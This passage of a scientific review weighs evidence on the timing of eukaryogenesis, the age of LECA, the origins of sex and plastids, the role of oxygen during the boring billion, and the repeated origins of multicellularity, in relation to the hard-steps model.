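| Machinery for bringing proteins into mitochondria | 2.24–1.99 Ga for one of the oldest genes |

The evidence for an early nucleus is the least direct. The enzymes that make RNA from a DNA template could have specialized before a membrane enclosed them, and Kay and colleagues themselves refer to a nucleus or "protonucleus".

They reject theories in which the mitochondrion came first and supplied the energy for everything else, such as the hydrogen hypothesis, in which a simple archaeon that consumed hydrogen formed a partnership with a bacterium that produced it. *Deep origin of eukaryotes outside Heimdallarchaeia within Asgardarchaeota* (2025) supports that hypothesis, because it reconstructs the common ancestor of eukaryotes and the Asgard archaea, their closest known relatives, as an organism that lived on hydrogen. It also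 dates this ancestor to before about 2.4 Ga, when oxygen built up in the air. The two studies therefore agree that the host lineage is old but disagree about what happened to it next.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, argues that the host's gene duplications may look much older than they are. Mitochondria turn some of the oxygen they use into reactive molecules that damage DNA; the lowest estimate he cites is one oxygen molecule in 500. The host's ancestors, unlike the bacterium's, had not evolved with oxygen. After the bacterium entered the host, the host's genes may have mutated very quickly, while selection favored changes that repaired or compensated for the damage. A molecular clock could make this short burst look like a long stretch of time, as it can when the genetic code gains an amino acid.

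Speijer points out that mitochondria gained about 75 extra protein parts after they entered the cell, at first only to stabilize components that mutations had weakened. Plastids, which entered cells that already had mitochondria, did not gain parts in this way. Many of the host's old duplicated genes also help repair DNA or break down damaged proteins, as expected if oxygen had been the problem.

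If a host gene duplicated at 2.2 Ga but the clock dated the duplication to 2.8 Ga, with LECA at 1.75 Ga, the gene would have had to change about 2.3 times as fast as the clock assumed all the way to LECA, or faster still in a shorter burst. Such a rate is high but not impossible.

The genes from the bacterium don't provide a clear test, because Kay and colleagues did not allow their duplications to be older than the bacterial lineage's split from its relatives. Many of these genes moved into the host's nucleus, where they would have suffered the same damage, so their duplications should also look too old. The oldest ones are close to the limit, which could mean either that the bacterium moved in soon after the split or that the dates would be older without the limit. Kay and colleagues' conclusions held up when they varied the ages in the large tree, but this doesn't rule out a burst.

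Speijer's other argument is that complex hosts without mitochondria should have left some descendants. Several Asgard archaea have been grown in the laboratory, and they have long protrusions but no internal compartments. This is weaker evidence, since extinct side branches are normal on a long stem and living archaea have had more than 2 Gyr to change. An archaeon with a nucleus would refute him, as he acknowledges.

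In *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of events using a different method. For each gene, they measured the genetic distance from LECA back to the nearest prokaryotic relative and divided it by the typical distance from LECA to the present. Genes from Asgard archaea had the longest distances, followed by genes from Planctomycetota, a group of bacteria. Genes from the ancestor of mitochondria and from another group of bacteria, Myxococcota, came later, at about the same time as each other. They conclude that eukaryotes arose gradually through a series of partnerships rather than in a single merger.

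This supports a late acquisition of the mitochondrion, but the evidence is not fully independent, because an oxidative burst would lengthen these genetic distances too. The order of events is more certain than the dates, and Speijer accepts that the order may be right.

### The age of LECA

The oldest fossils widely accepted as eukaryotes come from the McDermott Formation in northern Australia, which is 1.78–1.73 billion years old. In *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, Emmanuelle Javaux reports dissolving 42 rock samples from one drill core in acid and finding fossils in 20. One, *Dictyosphaera*, has a wall of tiny plates and a round opening with a lid. No known prokaryote makes such a structure, and building it probably required an internal skeleton and a system of membranes. Javaux concludes that the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) lived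 more than 1.75 billion years ago.

The fossils alone do not establish this. If Kay and colleagues are right that the host lineage had a cytoskeleton and internal membranes long before LECA, *Dictyosphaera* could belong to an extinct branch of the eukaryotic stem.

Some researchers think LECA lived much later, perhaps around 1.2 Ga. No undisputed fossil of a living eukaryotic group is older than about 1.05 Ga. The sterols typical of living eukaryotes' membranes appear in rocks only from about 0.8 Ga, and older rocks contain just their simpler precursors. But red algae had already existed for some 250 Myr by 0.8 Ga, so the absence of these sterols from older rocks is weak evidence of when LECA lived.

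*Clade Dynamics Support An Early Origin Of Crown Eukaryotes* (Cowing, 2026) summarizes C. Loron and N. Rodgers's statistical argument against a late LECA. Long stems are most likely in groups that diversify slowly. If LECA had lived as late as 1.4 Ga, eukaryotes would have diversified too slowly to produce the 2.5 to 10 million species alive today. Loron and Rodgers put the latest feasible date at about 1.70 Ga. Their argument would be weaker if diversification was slow at first and sped up later.

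Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, find that diversification did speed up, but they also date the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) to about 1.78 billion years ago (Ga). They compared ribosomal genes from nearly 76,000 types of eukaryote, many known only from environmental DNA, and used 77 fossil calibrations. Across 32 versions of the family tree, their central estimates for LECA ranged from 1.90 to 1.67 Ga.

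Adding one more fossil, *Rafatazmia*, moved their date for LECA to 2.05 Ga. *Rafatazmia* is a chain of large cells from central India. Bengtson, Sallstedt and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional preservation of cellular and subcellular structures*, dated it to about 1.6 Ga and interpreted it as a probable red alga. They saw a disk in the middle of each cell, which they took for a pyrenoid, a structure found inside the chloroplasts of many algae. They also saw possible pit plugs, which seal the openings between the cells of many red algae.

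Accepting that red algae existed by 1.6 Ga has a large effect on the dates. Sandin and colleagues otherwise date the common ancestor of red algae, green algae and plants to only 1.34 Ga, so that ancestor would have to be at least 260 Myr older. The molecular clock would then also give an older date for the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA).

There are good reasons to leave *Rafatazmia* out. *Experimental taphonomy of organelles and the fossil record of early eukaryote evolution* used experiments on decaying cells to argue that a pyrenoid would not normally survive without the chloroplast around it. Many of the supposed cell parts are irregular and seem to be made of the same mineral that filled empty spaces in the rock. The evidence for pit plugs is also poor, and without them there is little reason to call the fossil a red alga. Its age is uncertain too, since Javaux notes that the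 rocks could be as young as 1.07 Ga.

Rejecting *Rafatazmia* doesn't rule out an older LECA. Sandin and colleagues cite other clock studies that date the common ancestor of red algae, green algae and plants to before 1.6 Ga without using this fossil.

| Evidence | Date of LECA |
|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues' clock | 1.80–1.67 Ga |
| Sandin and colleagues' clock | About 1.78 Ga |
| The same clock with *Rafatazmia* | 2.10–1.97 Ga |
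| Loron and Rodgers's diversification model | Before about 1.70 Ga |
| Late-LECA reading of fossils and sterols | Around 1.2 Ga |

A date of about 1.75 Ga is the best working figure, with more room for error on the older side than on the younger.

### When did sex begin?

Sex in eukaryotes depends on meiosis, a form of cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, so that two of the resulting cells can fuse without the number doubling every generation. Living eukaryotes from all the main branches, including some in which nobody has observed sex, have the genes for meiosis, so the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) very probably had them too.

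Matsuo, Novák Vanclová and colleagues (2025), in *Eukaryotic Recombinases Duplicated After Divergence From Known Asgard Archaeal RadA*, tried to narrow down the date. The archaeal gene RadA helps repair broken DNA. Eukaryotes have two descendants of it: Rad51, used for general repairs, and DMC1, which works only in meiosis. They searched the genes of 196 eukaryotes and more than 150 archaea, including 32 Asgard archaea. Rad51 and DMC1 always grouped with each other and apart from every archaeal gene.

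RadA must therefore have split into these two genes after the host lineage diverged from the known Asgard archaea and before LECA. Kay and colleagues' dates put those two events more than a billion years apart. The test also tracks only one of dozens of proteins involved in meiosis, and some form of meiosis may have existed before the gene duplicated.

Fossils give only a minimum date. *Bangiomorpha*, a red alga from Arctic Canada, is about 1.05 billion years old, and palaeontologists interpret differences among its spores as evidence of sexual reproduction. *Divergence time estimates and the evolution of major lineages* questions its exact place among the red algae. This uncertainty hardly affects the date of sex, because any red alga, even one that branched off early, descends from the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA).

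Older papers often date *Bangiomorpha* to 1.2 Ga. Geologists then knew only that it was between 1.27 and 0.72 billion years old, and indirect evidence favored the older end of that range. A more precise date of 1.05 Ga appeared in 2018, but the older figure still appears in later papers such as *A molecular timescale for eukaryote evolution* (2021).

LECA almost certainly had sex, so sex almost certainly originated before 1.05 Ga, the age of *Bangiomorpha*. Dating the eukaryotic cell by LECA and sex by *Bangiomorpha* would put 0.7 Gyr between them, but this interval would come from the choice of markers. Carter's list of evenly spaced hard steps has a gap of at least 0.6 Gyr between eukaryotes and sex, which the evidence gives little reason to accept.

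Sex and the eukaryotic cell may not have had separate origins. Sex combines several processes, including cell fusion, chromosome pairing and the halving of chromosome number, which could have appeared at different times. *Uniting sex and eukaryote origins in an emerging oxygenic world* proposes that cell fusion came from archaea. In the living archaeon *Haloferax volcanii*, two cells can partly fuse, exchange DNA and separate again. If the host's ancestors did the same, this part of sex is older than the nucleus.

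The other parts of sex may have evolved together with the large eukaryotic genome. Bacteria and archaea pick up genes from one another a few at a time, and mathematical models suggest this is not enough to keep harmful mutations under control in a very large genome. Exchanging DNA along whole chromosomes works better. Matsuo and colleagues think the mitochondrion provided energy for a larger genome and added many of its own genes. They leave open whether this created a need for sex or sex came first and allowed the genome to grow.

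Giving sex and the eukaryotic cell a single date, as Szathmáry does, is the safest choice for estimating the spacing of the transitions. If they are listed separately, the interval between them is known only to be between zero and about 1.2 Gyr.

### Plastids

The bacterium that became the first plastids entered a cell on the lineage that led to red algae, green algae and plants. This must have happened after LECA and before the common ancestor of those groups. Sandin and colleagues' main dates therefore place it between about 1.78 and 1.34 Ga, and *Bangiomorpha* gives a firm minimum of 1.05 Ga.

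Other molecular clock studies have dated plastids to as early as 2.1 Ga, which is older than this report's preferred dates for the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA). Those studies also date LECA earlier, so combining a plastid date from one study with a LECA date from another is unsound.

Plastids also evolved a second time. The ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* took in a different photosynthetic bacterium between 140 and 90 Ma. By the reasoning in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, this second origin makes it unlikely that plastids were an extremely hard step. The eukaryotic cell has no known second origin.

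### Three dates for one transition

The table shows how the date chosen for the eukaryotic cell affects the intervals before and after it, with LUCA dated to 4.2 Ga and the common ancestor of living animals to 0.7 Ga.

| Date of the eukaryotic cell | What it marks | Interval since LUCA | Interval to animals | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Ga | Host lineage splits from known archaea | 1.3 Gyr | 2.2 Gyr | 1.7 |
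| 2.2 Ga | Bacterium is living inside the host | 2.0 Gyr | 1.5 Gyr | 0.75 |
| 1.75 Ga | LECA | 2.45 Gyr | 1.05 Gyr | 0.43 |

The earliest date is the least well supported. The University of Bristol's *Complex life developed earlier than previously thought, new study reveals* dates the start of the transition to almost 2.9 billion years ago, but if Speijer is right, the host lineage became complex only much later.

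The date of 2.2 Ga fits the individuality criterion best, because two organisms that had reproduced separately were then starting to reproduce together. But it marks only the start of the partnership, and either partner may have been able to live alone for some time afterwards.

The last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) is the best choice for comparison with animals, since both dates then refer to the last common ancestor of a living group. LECA also had all the main features of a eukaryotic cell, including sex. But the transition may have been complete long before LECA, in a lineage whose other branches all died out.

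The intervals between transitions get shorter over time if the eukaryotic cell is younger than 2.45 Ga, the midpoint between LUCA and the first animals, and longer if it is older. If LUCA dates to 3.9 Ga instead, the midpoint is 2.3 Ga. Dating the eukaryotic cell to 2.2 Ga then gives intervals of 1.7 and 1.5 Gyr, which are too similar to count as evidence of acceleration.

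## The boring billion and whether the environment set the timing

If the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) lived at 1.75 Ga and the common ancestor of living animals at about 0.7 Ga, just over a billion years separate them. Most of that time falls in the boring billion, from about 1.8 to 0.8 Ga. Geologists have traditionally described it as a time when the climate, the oceans and life hardly changed. If they are right, and animals could not evolve until the environment changed, the length of the interval is poor evidence of how hard it was for them to evolve.

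### How the period got its name

In 1995 the geologists Roger Buick, David Des Marais and Andrew Knoll called the middle of this period the "dullest time in Earth's history". *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History* (Lyons, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) traces the description to the carbon in limestone. When sediments bury a lot of organic matter, which is rich in light carbon, the carbon left in seawater and in the limestone that forms from it is heavier. The balance of light and heavy carbon in limestone barely moved during the boring billion, though it swung dramatically before and after. This suggests that sediments buried organic matter at a steady rate. Burial also leaves behind the oxygen that photosynthesis released when it made the organic matter, so geologists assumed that oxygen levels had been steady too.

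Some writers credit the nickname "boring billion" to the palaeontologist Martin Brasier, while *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* credits the geochemist Heinrich Holland. *The Boring Billion, a slingshot for Complex Life on Earth* disputes the idea of stasis but lists similarly flat records for isotopes of sulfur, molybdenum, chromium and strontium. There were no widespread glaciations, although the Sun was fainter than it is now and ice covered much of the planet before and after the period. The length of the day stayed at about 19 hours, according to *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, which mentions a proposal to call the period the "balanced billion" instead.

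### Oxygen and nutrients

Before about 2.4 Ga the air contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria had probably been releasing it through photosynthesis for hundreds of millions of years, but volcanic gases and dissolved iron used it up. Between about 2.4 and 2.1 Ga, production overtook consumption and oxygen began to build up in the air. Holland named this the Great Oxidation Event.

*Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) explains how sulfur isotopes largely settled the date of the rise of atmospheric oxygen. Air without oxygen has no ozone to block ultraviolet light, so the light breaks up sulfur dioxide from volcanoes and leaves unusual proportions of sulfur isotopes. Many rocks older than about 2.3 Ga have these proportions, and younger rocks almost never do. In models, the unusual proportions disappear once oxygen exceeds 0.001% of its present level.

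How far oxygen rose above that threshold is much less certain. Estimates for the boring billion run from 0.01% to 10% of the present level. Kasting and Ji favor about 10%, because a much lower level would have been unstable. At that lower level, volcanic gases would have used up more oxygen than the weathering of old organic matter did. Weathering slows when oxygen is scarce, which helps stop the level from falling further, but volcanic gases have no such stabilizing effect. The atmosphere could have returned to its earlier state, but the sulfur isotopes show that it never did.

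In *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, Wang and Li (2026) estimate that oxygen was only 0.1–1% of today's level between 2.0 and 1.4 Ga. Their estimate relies on oxygen-17, a rare isotope. Reactions driven by sunlight slightly deplete the oxygen in the air of this isotope, and sulfate that forms from sulfur minerals and that oxygen carries the same depletion. Sulfate records the air more directly than most ocean sediments do, but converting the depletion into an oxygen level requires a model. Wang and Li say that these models need improvement, so the disagreement remains open. The usual upper limit is 40%, because the deep ocean would not have stayed free of oxygen if the air had held more.

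An ocean like this was probably short of nutrients. Lyons and colleagues describe how minerals that form in iron-rich water remove phosphorus, which every cell needs to make DNA. Where the water contained hydrogen sulfide, it also lost molybdenum, which microbes use to turn nitrogen from the air into a form cells can use. *Continental weathering-phosphogenesis coupling across the ediacaran-cambrian transition, Southwestern China* (2026) considers phosphorus the more likely limit, because iron-rich oceans could still have supported these microbes. It also repeats the traditional view that evolution stagnated.

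### Did life stand still?

People who call the period boring may mean that no major transition was completed in it or, more strongly, that little happened in it. Fossils seem at first to support the stronger claim. Lyons and colleagues count only 30 to 40 kinds of eukaryote from the middle of the Proterozoic (the eon from 2.5 to 0.54 Ga), and many of these lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Variety increased only at around 0.8 Ga. The new kinds included amoebae with vase-shaped shells, which probably ate other eukaryotes, and organisms with tiny mineral scales, which may have been a defense against such predators.

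Single cells without hard parts fossilize poorly, and those that do fossilize are difficult to identify. Sandin and colleagues therefore reconstructed the period from living organisms, using the same family trees that date LECA to about 1.78 Ga. They grouped ribosomal gene sequences that were at least 99% identical and treated each group as roughly one species, which gave 75,975 groups. Ribosomal genes alone cannot resolve the deepest branches, so they took the arrangement of those branches from studies that used many more genes. Then, for each of the largest branches, called supergroups, they fitted models of how often lineages split and die out.

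Discoba, a group of single-celled organisms, was the first supergroup to diversify, at 1.59 Ga. Amoebozoa, which contains many of the amoebae, followed at 1.35 Ga, and the supergroup of red algae, green algae and plants at 1.34 Ga. The rest, including those that contain animals and fungi, arose within about 200 Myr, starting at 1.275 Ga. Most supergroups therefore date from the Mesoproterozoic (1.6–1.0 Ga), in the middle of the boring billion. Sandin and colleagues conclude that living groups were diverse nearly 800 Myr before fossils show a comparable variety of forms.

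In most supergroups, the number of lineages grew slowly but steadily. The algae and plants were an exception and diversified quickly from the start, perhaps because plastids had given them a new source of energy. Sandin and colleagues also found that the rate at which new species formed changed about once per 2 billion years of branch length, summed across all branches, in the Mesoproterozoic, and about once per 5.7 billion in the era that followed. They suggest that important innovations were more common early on, the opposite of what one would expect from stasis. But few branches survive from so long ago, so the early figure rests on much less data.

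A tree of living species has other limits as a record of the past:

- Lineages that died out completely are missing. A group could have dominated the Mesoproterozoic ocean and left no trace in the tree.
- Recent lineages have had little time to go extinct. Even if species form and die out at constant rates, diversification will therefore appear to speed up towards the present. The models try to correct for this, but different histories of speciation and extinction can produce very similar trees.
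- Sandin and colleagues estimate that they sampled only 50–77% of living eukaryotic diversity. When they compared their sequences with a separate collection of 335,662 short ones, only 3.2% matched exactly.
- The models do not include mass extinctions, which are difficult to detect from living species alone.
- The number of lineages does not show how common or how complex the organisms were.

These problems affect the rates more than the basic conclusion. If LECA lived at about 1.75 Ga, the red alga *Bangiomorpha* alone shows that several major branches had separated by 1.05 Ga. Other fossils include simple multicellular eukaryotes from about 1.64 Ga and a green alga from 0.95 Ga. Some fossils from 1.15–0.9 Ga have small oval holes that look like they were made by predators, which would make predation much older than the vase-shaped shells.

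The chemistry also changed more than the carbon record suggests. Wang and Li find that oxygen rose above 1% of its present level between 1.4 and 1.0 Ga, in the middle of the boring billion. Lyons and colleagues report signs of higher oxygen around 1.4 Ga, although some might reflect local conditions.

The weaker claim, that no major transition was completed during the boring billion, depends on which transitions are listed and how they are dated. It roughly holds for the 1995 list if we date the eukaryotic cell to LECA and multicellularity to the origin of animals, though the best estimate for LECA falls slightly after the period began. The claim fails for Szathmáry's and Herron's lists, which include plastids, because molecular clocks date the origin of plastids to this period. It also fails if the first simple multicellular eukaryotes count as the transition to multicellularity.

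### The gating argument

Mills and colleagues propose that evolution seemed slow because the planet was not ready for its later steps. This is environmental gating, and they offer it as an alternative to the hard-steps model, in which the steps themselves were extremely improbable. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Eukaryotic cells, animals and humans each needed conditions that did not exist on the early Earth.
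2. Those conditions took hundreds of millions or billions of years to arrive.
3. Once they existed, each step was likely to happen fairly soon.
4. The dates of the steps therefore reflect the history of the planet rather than the difficulty of the steps.

Oxygen is their main example. The table gives their estimates of how much each step needed, as a percentage of the present level.

| Step | Oxygen needed | When the air reached this level |
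|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001–0.4% | During the Great Oxidation Event, if not before |
| Animals | About 0.1–1% | Disputed, between about 2.2 and 0.8 Ga |
| Permanent human settlement | 53–59% | 0.42–0.40 Ga |
| Open fires | About 88% | At around the same time |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. By that measure, the air has been suitable for us for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Mills and colleagues use this to answer Carter, who could think of no reason for intelligent life to arrive so late if it evolved easily. In their view, we live fairly close to the end of the planet's habitable lifetime because the window for humans opened late.

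Most geologists would accept the first two premises in some form. The third matters most, because an environment that became suitable late would explain why a step did not happen earlier, but would not show that the step was likely to happen afterwards. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to hard steps, and do not claim to have refuted them. Much of their case for the third premise consists of other explanations for why some steps seem to have happened only once.

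If they are right, the spacing of the transitions depends on the spacing of environmental changes. In Wang and Li's chronology, the three known rises in oxygen began at about 2.4, 1.4 and 0.44 Ga, giving intervals of 1.0 and 0.96 Gyr. Transitions that promptly followed these rises would be almost evenly spaced. However, the record is too coarse to rule out other rises in between, so better data could show less even spacing.

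### Testing it on eukaryotes and animals

The origin of the eukaryotic cell only partly supports the idea that oxygen set the timing. Kay and colleagues date much of the host cell's internal skeleton and membranes to between 3.0 and 2.25 Ga, when the oceans contained very little oxygen. On these dates, the host began to grow complex before the Great Oxidation Event. The mitochondrion fits the idea better. It uses oxygen to release energy, and its partnership with the host was probably under way by about 2.2 Ga, soon after oxygen began to build up in the air. If Speijer is right that damage from oxygen makes the host's genes look too old, more of the cell's complexity could have followed the rise in oxygen.

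Oxygen does not obviously explain the next 450 Myr, from the start of the partnership to LECA. Mills and colleagues estimate that there was enough oxygen for a eukaryotic cell throughout. The cell may have taken that long to evolve, unless it was complete well before LECA.

The timing of animals is harder to explain by gating. If oxygen stood at 10% of its present level, as Kasting and Ji think, there was enough for small animals about 1.5 Gyr before the first ones appeared. Wang and Li's figures put oxygen above 1% by 1.0 Ga at the latest, which still leaves a delay of about 0.3 Gyr. The rise in oxygen and the first animals are close in time only if oxygen stayed below 1% until around 0.8 Ga. Some measurements of chromium isotopes suggest that it did, but others suggest a rise by 1.35 Ga.

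Lyons and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning. Geologists long lacked good chemical evidence for a second rise in oxygen, so they often treated the appearance of the first animals as evidence of one. They cannot then use that appearance to show that the rise allowed animals to evolve.

The thresholds come mainly from the physiology of living animals, and a many-celled body might have needed more oxygen to evolve than it needs to survive. Mills and colleagues discuss an experiment with snowflake yeast, a laboratory strain that grows in clusters. The clusters evolved to be much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of the present level, but at 27% they stayed close to their original size. One likely reason is that a little oxygen helps only the cells near the surface, so small clusters do better than large ones. Low oxygen could therefore have held back large bodies more than no oxygen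 would have. But yeast is a poor model for the ancestors of animals, which probably had beating hairs that could have drawn fresh water past their cells.

Gating explains when animals became large and active better than it explains when they originated. Large, active animals need much more oxygen, and Wang and Li link their spread into deeper water to the rise in oxygen that began at 0.44 Ga. They describe oxygen in the earlier period as a constraint that allowed evolution but did not directly trigger it.

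Something other than oxygen may have delayed the first animals. The phosphorus content of sediments rose sharply between about 720 and 635 Ma, which overlaps with the molecular clock date for animals (745–658 Ma). *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* emphasizes movements of the crust, and Mills and colleagues also mention temperature, salinity and ozone. They think several conditions together probably explain the timing better than any one alone. This is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because with so many candidates and such uncertain dates, at least one condition is likely to have changed shortly before almost any transition.

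### Life made the oxygen

The rise of oxygen depended on life itself. Before life began, oxygen made up about one part in a trillion of the air near the ground, according to *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*. Photosynthesis produced nearly all the oxygen that came later. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was itself extremely unlikely to evolve, then the hypothesis that low oxygen delayed eukaryotes and animals only moves the improbability from them to cyanobacteria.

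Mills and colleagues reply that this step may not have been hard either, and that the Great Oxidation Event was bound to follow it. On one view, oxygen built up within about 100,000 years of the first cyanobacteria. On another, it took hundreds of millions of years, until slow changes in the crust and volcanoes reduced the supply of gases that consumed oxygen. On both views, the rise needed only time. They accept that if the rises in oxygen were unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model would survive in which the hard steps were geological.

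The last rise in oxygen also depended on earlier transitions. Wang and Li attribute much of it to land plants, which increased the burial of organic matter and the supply of nutrients to the sea. Land plants are multicellular eukaryotes with plastids, so three entries on Szathmáry's list helped produce air that humans can breathe. This is a kind of feedback between transitions, but it worked through the atmosphere and took hundreds of millions of years.

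### Could the dates settle it?

The dates alone are weak evidence for or against environmental gating. Mills and colleagues list five steps that others have called hard: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. Using the oldest undisputed evidence for each, they find an average gap of 0.84 Gyr, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest. They acknowledge that supporters of hard steps expect roughly this spacing, but a series of environmental changes could also produce it.

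Even a hard step will sometimes closely follow a change in the environment by chance, so close timing doesn't by itself show that the environment set the date. Suppose that there was enough oxygen for mitochondria from 2.4 Ga, that the partnership that produced them began at 2.2 Ga, and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If the partnership and two later steps were all hard, the partnership would still begin within 200 Myr of oxygen becoming sufficient about 17% of the time. A step can also be hard and have to wait for the environment. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that later steps had to wait for oxygen, those steps still looked hard.

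Repeated origins soon after a rise in oxygen would be better evidence that low oxygen had delayed the transition, because it should have held back many lineages at once. A single origin long afterwards would suggest that the step was difficult, unless the first lineage to succeed prevented others from doing so, or others succeeded but died out without leaving recognizable fossils.

Better measurements of the conditions each step required would also help. If experiments showed that simple animals could evolve at 0.1% of the present oxygen level, and rocks showed that the air had passed 1% by 1.4 Ga, a lack of oxygen could not explain why animals appeared only at about 0.7 Ga. If animals instead needed a high oxygen level that the air first reached shortly before 0.7 Ga, that would support gating, provided that researchers had estimated the required level without using the date of the first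 animals.

Mills and colleagues also propose looking at other planets. If life is a hard step, gases produced by living things should be rare in the air of Earth-like planets. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have air like the early Earth's, and few should have much oxygen. If no step is hard, oxygen should be common on planets that are old enough. This would be a good test of the early steps, but astronomers could not tell from oxygen whether anything like a eukaryotic cell had evolved. They would need a much less ambiguous sign, such as evidence of technology.

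## Repeated origins of multicellularity and eusociality

The number of times a transition happened on Earth is a good guide to how difficult it was. Eukaryotes became multicellular dozens of times. Eusociality evolved at least 15 times on a loose definition. In eusocial species, such as ants and termites, most members of a colony do not breed. The eukaryotic cell has only one known origin.

### From a count to a rate

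If a transition happened *m* times in *T* years of opportunity, its rate was about *m*/*T*. Suppose eukaryotes have become multicellular 25 times since LECA, which lived about 1.75 Ga. That is an average of one origin every 70 Myr. If the origins were independent and the rate was constant, the 95% range for the average wait is 47 to 108 Myr. A hard step would almost never happen 25 times in that period.

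Observers were bound to find the origin they descend from, so only other origins are evidence about the rate. Without our own origin, the count for multicellularity falls from 25 to 24, and the count for the eukaryotic cell falls from one to zero. A count of zero rules out only short average waits. If the average wait had been under about 0.7 Gyr, a second eukaryotic cell would have had at least a 95% chance of arising in the 2.2 Gyr since the first partnership began.

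The formula gives a rate for the whole planet. The number of lineages that could become multicellular grew from a few to millions, so the rate for any one lineage was far lower, and the rate for the planet has probably risen. The formula also misses origins that left neither living descendants nor recognizable fossils.

### How many times did multicellularity evolve?

Published counts of the origins of multicellularity range from two to about a hundred, mainly because biologists define multicellularity differently. In *Diversity of 'simple' multicellular eukaryotes*, Lamża (2023) identified 45 independent lineages of six types, and thinks the true number is probably close to a hundred because many groups are poorly known. *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* gives at least 50 origins in eukaryotes and several dozen more in prokaryotes. *The evolution of multicellular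 complexity* counts only 14 in eukaryotes, because it assumes a single origin within each group whose history is uncertain.

Stricter definitions of multicellularity give fewer origins. *The many roads to and from multicellularity* counts more than 25 if any lasting group of cells qualifies, but 11 if the cells must signal to one another and the group must have heritable traits. Madhani and Nejad Kourki (2024), in *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, accept at most 11 cases as complex and regard only animals and land plants as uncontroversial. Fungi account for much of the disagreement. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* attributes 8 to 11 origins of complex multicellularity to fungi alone.

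| What counts as multicellular | Origins in eukaryotes | Average wait since 1.75 Ga |
|---|---|---|
| Any lasting group of cells, including likely undiscovered cases | About 100 | 18 Myr |
| Lineages that Lamża identified | 45 | 39 Myr |
| Older count on a broad definition | More than 25 | Less than 70 Myr |
| Cells signal and the group has heritable traits | 11 | 160 Myr |
| Complex beyond dispute | 2 | 0.9 Gyr |

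An even narrower definition leaves only one origin, that of animals. Mills and colleagues note that animal cells can swallow other cells, an ability animals use for feeding, immunity and development. Land plants and mushroom-forming fungi lack this ability because their cells have rigid walls. Some biologists therefore regard animal multicellularity as unique. But almost any event is unique if described in enough detail, so this is weak evidence of how hard it was for a complex body to evolve.

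How the cells come together also matters. In clonal multicellularity, cells stay attached after they divide. In aggregative multicellularity, separate cells gather into a group, as the slime molds called dictyostelids do when they starve. *The Acrasis kona genome and developmental transcriptomes reveal deep origins* lists eight known aggregative cases. Most involve only a few closely related species, which suggests that aggregative lineages seldom last. Dictyostelids are the main exception, with more than 150 species and an age of 300–600 Myr.

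Clonal multicellularity produced all the large groups: animals, fungi, land plants, red algae and brown algae. One advantage, as Bourke (2023) explains in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, is that cells in a new clonal group are genetically identical, so a cell that gives up reproduction still passes on all its genes through its neighbors. A group formed when separate cells come together can contain unrelated cells that gain by cheating.

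Counting origins also requires deciding how to treat reversals. *The evolutionary origins of streptophyte multicellularity* infers that land plants and their closest green algal relatives had a multicellular ancestor about a billion years ago, but that several of its descendants became single-celled again, and one of those single-celled lineages became multicellular repeatedly. *A deep genetic structure phylogenomically frames the closest algal relatives* likewise finds a 99% probability that the ancestor of the algae closest to land plants was single-celled, and infers several later returns to multicellularity. These returns show that becoming multicellular can be easy, but they are not fully independent trials, because a lineage with multicellular ancestors may have kept useful genes.

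### From simple to complex bodies

In Sandin and colleagues' summary of the fossil record, simple multicellular eukaryotes appear only about 110 Myr after the preferred date for LECA. Large, complex organisms came much later.

| Event | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multicellular eukaryotes | About 1.64 Ga | Fossils |
| Red algae | 1.05 Ga | *Bangiomorpha* fossils |
| Green algae | 0.95 Ga | *Proterocladus* fossils |
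| Animals | 745–658 Ma | Molecular clock |
| Land plants | About 470 Ma | Fossil spores |
| Fungi with fruiting bodies | About 410 Ma | Fossils |

The red and green algae in the table were simple branching or unbranched threads, though some had a specialized base that anchored them. Multicellular ancestors of land plants existed for about 500 Myr before plants colonized the land.

None of the 11 lineages in the strict count has an undisputed fossil record older than *Bangiomorpha*. If all 11 arose after 1.05 Ga, a constant rate of origin since LECA would produce that pattern only about 0.4% of the time. Either earlier examples died out or complex multicellularity became more likely, perhaps because there were more lineages or because conditions had improved.

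### Evolving multicellularity in a test tube

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, tested how quickly the first step could happen. They used baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, and took advantage of the fact that clusters sink faster than single cells:

1. They grew ten populations of genetically identical yeast in shaken tubes of nutrient liquid.
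2. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, then transferred only the bottom 1% of the liquid to a fresh tube.
3. After a week they replaced the wait with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge.
4. They continued for 60 daily transfers.

The first clusters the researchers studied had evolved within 14 to 28 transfers, and by the 60th transfer clusters dominated all ten populations. The cells had stayed attached after dividing rather than clumping together, which produced the branching shapes that gave "snowflake yeast" its name. Clusters were 34% fitter than single cells when the researchers selected for sinking. Without that selection, clusters seemed to be about 10% less fit, though this difference could have been due to chance.

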